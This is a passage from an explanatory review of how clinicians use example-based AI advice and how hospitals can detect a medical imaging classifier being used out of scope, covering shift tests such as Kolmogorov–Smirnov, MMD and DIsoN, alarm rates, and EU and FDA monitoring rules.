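Some of the gain could come from seeing the photos a second time, because no group repeated the task without examples. Choosing the most common diagnosis among the six examples would have been right 89% of the time, and only two of the nine readers did better than that. So the experiment shows that doctors can benefit from examples that are usually right, but it is weaker evidence on whether they notice when the examples are wrong. In 12 of the 20 cases where a reader gave up a right diagnosis, the new, wrong one matched the most common diagnosis among the examples.

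*Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point* (2026) describes similar findings in the wider research on AI support for skin diagnosis. A pooled analysis of 12 studies found that groups of clinicians were more accurate with AI support, and that non-dermatologists gained the most, but the benefit can vary with how a system presents its advice.

### Unfamiliar inputs

Examples seem most likely to help when the input comes from outside the training data and the examples plainly don't match it, but none of these experiments tested that situation. In Gassner and colleagues' experiment, for instance, every lesion belonged to one of the seven diagnoses in the reference set.

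The closest test used adversarial photos. Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen altered 150 photos in each of their two datasets just enough to make the classifier wrong, then mixed them with unaltered photos without telling the participants. In the dataset of everyday photos, people who were shown neighbours rejected 75% of the wrong labels, about four percentage points more than people who were shown only the classifier's confidence. The classifier labelled one bee-eater as a lorikeet, for example, and the three lorikeets shown beside it had a blue and orange pattern that the bee-eater lacked. In the dog dataset, people did best when they were shown only the confidence, and the neighbours often came from a breed almost identical to the right one.

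An adversarial photo still looks like an ordinary photo to a person, so these results may not carry over to a scan that is visibly strange. But they suggest that a person needs to know which differences matter. A radiologist could probably see that a collapsed lung doesn't match three effusions, but would find it much harder to judge whether an X-ray from a new machine is too different from three taken on an old one.

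The distance to the examples could help with that judgement, but none of the experiments showed it to participants. Participants in Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen's study saw neighbours and a confidence score, and those in Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen's study saw neighbours and the share that agreed, so neither group could tell whether the neighbours were unusually far away. A raw distance would mean little to most people, but a hospital could convert it into a rank, such as "further from its neighbours than 99% of ordinary scans".

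A useful experiment would give some radiologists the examples, some the distance with an uncertainty estimate, and some all three, then test them on a mix of ordinary and unfamiliar scans. If the examples didn't help radiologists who already had the numbers, the hospital could rely on an automatic alarm and leave the examples off the screen.

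## Detecting that a deployed model is used out of scope

Suppose the hospital starts using its X-ray classifier every day. The developer validated it for sorting a waiting list, on scans of adults from two scanner models. A year later, the children's ward starts sending it scans, and a night doctor starts using it to decide who can go home. Both are out-of-scope uses, meaning uses on a population, device or task for which the developer did not validate the classifier. *A normative framework for artificial intelligence as a sociotechnical system in healthcare* uses the term "practice shift" for the first kind, where a system is used on patients it was not intended for.

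A model can be competent at a task that is outside its intended scope. The classifier may classify children's scans accurately, but nobody has measured its error rate on them. In the night doctor's case, the scans are the same but the error rate the hospital can accept has changed, and no score computed from the images can detect that.

When a model is used on a new population, each image can still look ordinary on its own. Koch, Baumgartner and Berens (2024), in *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms*, trained a network to grade diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease caused by diabetes, on photos from many hospitals. It detected 66% of the cases serious enough to refer, but the figure ranged from 79% for Indian patients to 50% for Native American patients. (The 50% is rough, because the published accuracy implies only about 45 such cases among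 Native American patients.) At a clinic with mostly Native American patients, the network might miss many more cases than the overall figure suggests. Yet an outlier detector would not flag the photos, because each would resemble some of the training photos.

### How many alarms are right

In an easier case, the out-of-scope scans do look different. The hospital processes 1,000 scans a day, and 10 of them are out of scope. A detector that catches 95% of these 10 and flags 20% of the other 990 raises, on average, 9.5 correct alarms and 198 false ones a day. If checking a flagged scan takes two minutes, the hospital spends almost seven hours a day on it.

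Raising the threshold reduces the false alarms but misses more of the scans the detector is there to catch:

| In-scope scans flagged | False alarms per day | Out-of-scope scans caught | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 198 | 9.5 of 10 | 5% |
| 5% | 50 | 8.0 of 10 | 14% |
| 1% | 10 | 5.6 of 10 | 36% |
| 0.1% | 1 | 2.7 of 10 | 73% |

(The last three rows assume that the scores of both groups follow normal distributions with the same spread.)

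This detector has an AUROC of 0.96, which is higher than most scores on medical images. But in-scope scans outnumber out-of-scope scans 99 to 1, so even a small false-alarm rate can produce many more false alarms than correct ones.

The hospital can learn more from the total number of alarms than from any single alarm. With no out-of-scope scans, the detector would still raise about 200 alarms on an average day, and chance would typically move that number by about 13, so seven or eight extra alarms from out-of-scope scans wouldn't stand out. Over 30 days, however, the extra alarms would raise the expected total from 6,000 to 6,225, while chance would typically move it by only about 70. The hospital could therefore notice that something had changed, even if it couldn't tell which scans were responsible.

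### Comparing recent cases with a reference period

Batch monitoring applies this idea directly to the scores. The hospital picks a reference period in which it knows the model worked acceptably, and computes a score for each scan from that period, such as its neighbour distance or softmax confidence. It then computes the same score for recent scans and tests whether the two sets of scores could plausibly come from the same distribution.

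A common choice is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which uses the largest gap between two cumulative curves:

$$D = \max_t \left| F_{\text{ref}}(t) - F_{\text{new}}(t) \right|$$

Here $F(t)$ is the share of scans with a score of at most $t$. Suppose that 50% of reference scans have a neighbour distance of at most 0.4, but only 40% of recent scans do, and that this is the largest gap at any distance. Then $D$ is 0.10. If the hospital accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm, the test flags a shift when $D$ exceeds about 0.07 with 2,000 reference scans and 500 recent ones. With only 50 recent scans, the threshold is about 0.19, and the test would miss the same gap.

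Whole embeddings need a different test. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) takes the average similarity of scans within each period and subtracts the average similarity between periods:

$$\text{MMD}^2 = \overline{\kappa}_{\text{ref,ref}} + \overline{\kappa}_{\text{new,new}} - 2\,\overline{\kappa}_{\text{ref,new}}$$

where $\kappa$ is a similarity that fades with the distance between two embeddings. To judge whether the result is unusually large, a program shuffles the scans between the two periods many times and recomputes it.

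Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI*, tested comparisons of classifier outputs and of embeddings on chest X-rays, mammograms and retinal photos. Comparing outputs worked best when a disease became more or less common. But when the balance of men and women changed in the chest X-rays, comparing outputs detected fewer than 5% of the shifts, no better than the false-alarm rate. Comparing embeddings from encoders trained without labels detected 85% of those shifts with 250 recent images and all of them with 1,000, while the classifier's own embeddings did worse. Running both tests together detected more than 80% of nearly every kind of shift with 1,000 recent images.

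A winter wave of pneumonia could set off such an alarm even when the model is used within scope. Roschewitz and colleagues therefore estimate how common the disease has become, resample the reference set to match, and test again. If the difference between the embeddings disappears, they attribute the shift to the change in disease rate. With 500 recent images, this method correctly identified 85% of the shifts in disease rate.

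### How many cases it takes

Koch and colleagues measured how much data a manufacturer would need to detect a shift after releasing its product. Their best test trains a second classifier to tell reference photos from recent ones. If the classifier can do this on photos it wasn't trained on, the two groups differ. The table gives results for several simulated shifts, each replacing all the recent photos with photos of one kind. The test also needs as many reference photos as recent ones.

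| Recent photos show | Photos for training the test | Further photos for running it | Shifts detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images too poor to interpret | 100 | about 50 | 100% |
| Patients with other eye diseases | 1,000 | 100 | 100% |
| Only the lowest acceptable image quality | 1,000 | 200 | 96% |
| A single ethnic group | 1,000 | 500 | 93% |
| Only women | 30,000 | 500 | 79% |

The shift in the first row is the only one that involves photos unlike any in the reference data, and it is by far the easiest to detect. A clinic that takes 50 photos a day would need three days to detect it, 22 days for the second shift and 610 for the last. The last shift was fairly harmless, since the network found 66% of referable cases in both sexes.

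These numbers overstate how easily the hospital could detect a shift, because a ward that contributes 1% of the scans changes the mixture far less than a complete replacement does. Koch and colleagues found that weaker shifts were harder to detect. They also stress that a shift doesn't necessarily reduce accuracy, so an alarm is a reason to investigate, not proof of failure. Neither study tested monitoring neighbour distances, though MMD is a similar measure.

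Even when nothing has changed, a test with a 5% false alarm rate goes off two or three times a year if run weekly and about 18 times if run daily. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* recommends control charts, which plot a statistic over time with limits set to keep false alarms rare without delaying real ones too much. Because correct diagnoses often arrive late, *TRIAGE* recommends monitoring confidence and input statistics in the meantime, then rechecking accuracy on newly collected cases. It also recommends monitoring subgroups separately, because one can change while the overall figure stays stable.

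Simple rules can detect some out-of-scope use without embeddings. If each image comes with the patient's age and the scanner model, a rule can reject images of children and images from unvalidated machines. Roschewitz and colleagues point out that such rules can check only the information a hospital records. For other shifts, examples might help an engineer identify what changed after an alarm. An engineer who compared the most distant recent scans with their nearest reference scans would probably recognize a children's ward quickly, but might not notice a change in the patients' ethnic mix.

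### Keeping a reference set

A hospital that buys a classifier may not have the training data to compare its scans with. Wagner, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *DIsoN*, note that privacy, law and commercial interests often prevent a developer from sharing its training images, or even their embeddings. Size is also an obstacle, but mostly for displaying the training images, since a million X-rays of 10 megabytes each take up 10 terabytes, while a million embeddings of 2,048 numbers each take up about 8 gigabytes.

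The hospital could build a reference set from its own scans instead. This keeps the data in the hospital, but the distance measures how unusual a scan is for the hospital, not for the model. If the children's ward has used the classifier from the first day, the reference set will contain many children's scans, so new ones won't trigger the alarm.

Reference sets also go out of date. *Developing medical imaging AI for emerging infectious diseases* describes a model trained on data from before vaccination to predict COVID-19 deaths, which would badly overestimate the risk afterwards. A vaccinated patient's scan might have very close neighbours in the old data, so the distance would look normal even though those neighbours' outcomes were misleading.

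If the hospital adds every new scan to the reference set, the alarm will stop flagging out-of-scope use that has become routine there. It is safer to add scans from a new machine or ward only after checking the model's error rate on them. Retraining the network also requires recomputing all the stored embeddings, because distances in the old network and the new one aren't comparable.

### Comparing scans without sharing them

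Wagner and colleagues designed DIsoN (Decentralized Isolation Networks) for a developer that keeps its training images and a hospital that keeps its scans. It measures how hard it is to train a network to separate one new scan from the training data:

1. The developer sends the hospital a copy of a network that starts from the classifier's own parameters, with a new output for "training image" or "new scan".
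2. The hospital trains its copy briefly on the new scan, while the developer trains another copy on the training images.
3. The hospital returns its parameters, and the developer averages the two copies, with a weight of 0.8 on its own.
4. They repeat this until the averaged network reliably recognizes the new scan and at least 85% of the training images.

An unfamiliar scan should be easy to separate from the training images, so the alarm is triggered if separation takes only a few rounds. Random cropping and similar changes stop the network from memorizing the scan. The version that worked best uses only training images from the class that the classifier predicted, which makes ordinary scans harder to separate.

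The table gives AUROCs for detecting foreign images. CIDER and PALM are the prototype-based training methods mentioned earlier, and the tissue columns show averages over seven near-OOD and two far-OOD sets.

| Score | X-rays: pacemakers | Skin: rulers | Ultrasound: annotations | Tissue: near | Tissue: far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.81 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.56 | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.90 |
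| CIDER | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.87 |
| PALM | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.99 |
| DIsoN | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.98 |

DIsoN leads in four of the five columns. Wagner and colleagues conclude that comparing a scan directly with the training data helps, but their main comparison of methods leaves out neighbour distance, the obvious way to do this with less computation. It therefore doesn't show whether training a network for every scan is worth the extra computation when the embeddings are available.

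The method would also be harder to use daily than the results suggest. If the scores were spread as in the alarm table, an AUROC of 0.84 would mean flagging about 59% of in-scope scans to catch 95% of out-of-scope ones, or nearly 600 false alarms a day. Each scan takes 40 seconds to 4 minutes to process, so 1,000 scans would take 11 to 67 hours of computing, with the developer's server involved throughout. The method may not fully protect privacy either, since parameters trained on a single scan could reveal something about it. Because the training images never leave the developer, the radiologist gets no examples with the alarm.

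### What regulators ask for

Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, the manufacturer must run a surveillance system for the device's whole lifetime, take corrective action where necessary and report it to the authorities, according to Koch and colleagues' summary of Articles 83 to 86. Koch and colleagues suggest adding periodic shift tests to that system. When a test finds a shift, the manufacturer would check whether it violates the intended use and whether it could reduce accuracy. The duties they summarize concern the product as a whole and include no requirement for warnings on individual patients' scans.

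The main US document, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, is still a draft. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published it in January 2025 as non-binding recommendations. Finalizing it is among the agency's top priorities for fiscal year 2027, according to *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026).

In the draft, the FDA recommends that manufacturers describe the intended users, setting and workflow, list compatible scanners and imaging protocols, and report accuracy for important subgroups. The label should also disclose known limitations, such as training data that included only a few patients with a rare form of a disease. This information helps hospital staff recognize out-of-scope use if they read the label.

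The FDA recommends a post-release monitoring plan that covers changes in patients, disease rates, input data and users' behaviour. It generally doesn't require manufacturers to submit this plan under the 510(k) route, which is for devices substantially equivalent to one already on the market. For other routes, it may make the plan a condition. The FDA has already finalized separate guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (current version August 2025), which lets manufacturers get planned changes to a model authorized in advance. That could shorten the time between finding a problem and fixing it. For generative AI devices, the FDA (2026) has so far requested comments on monitoring, among other topics, in a discussion paper.

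The draft's recommendations on labelling and monitoring don't include a warning when a particular case is unfamiliar. The closest recommendation is that manufacturers describe any algorithm they use to check input quality, but they don't have to use one. The FDA does caution that poorly designed explainability tools could "significantly mislead users", and it recommends that manufacturers validate these tools for their intended users. To follow this recommendation, a manufacturer that wanted to show similar X-rays beside each prediction would need evidence from radiologists that the display helps.
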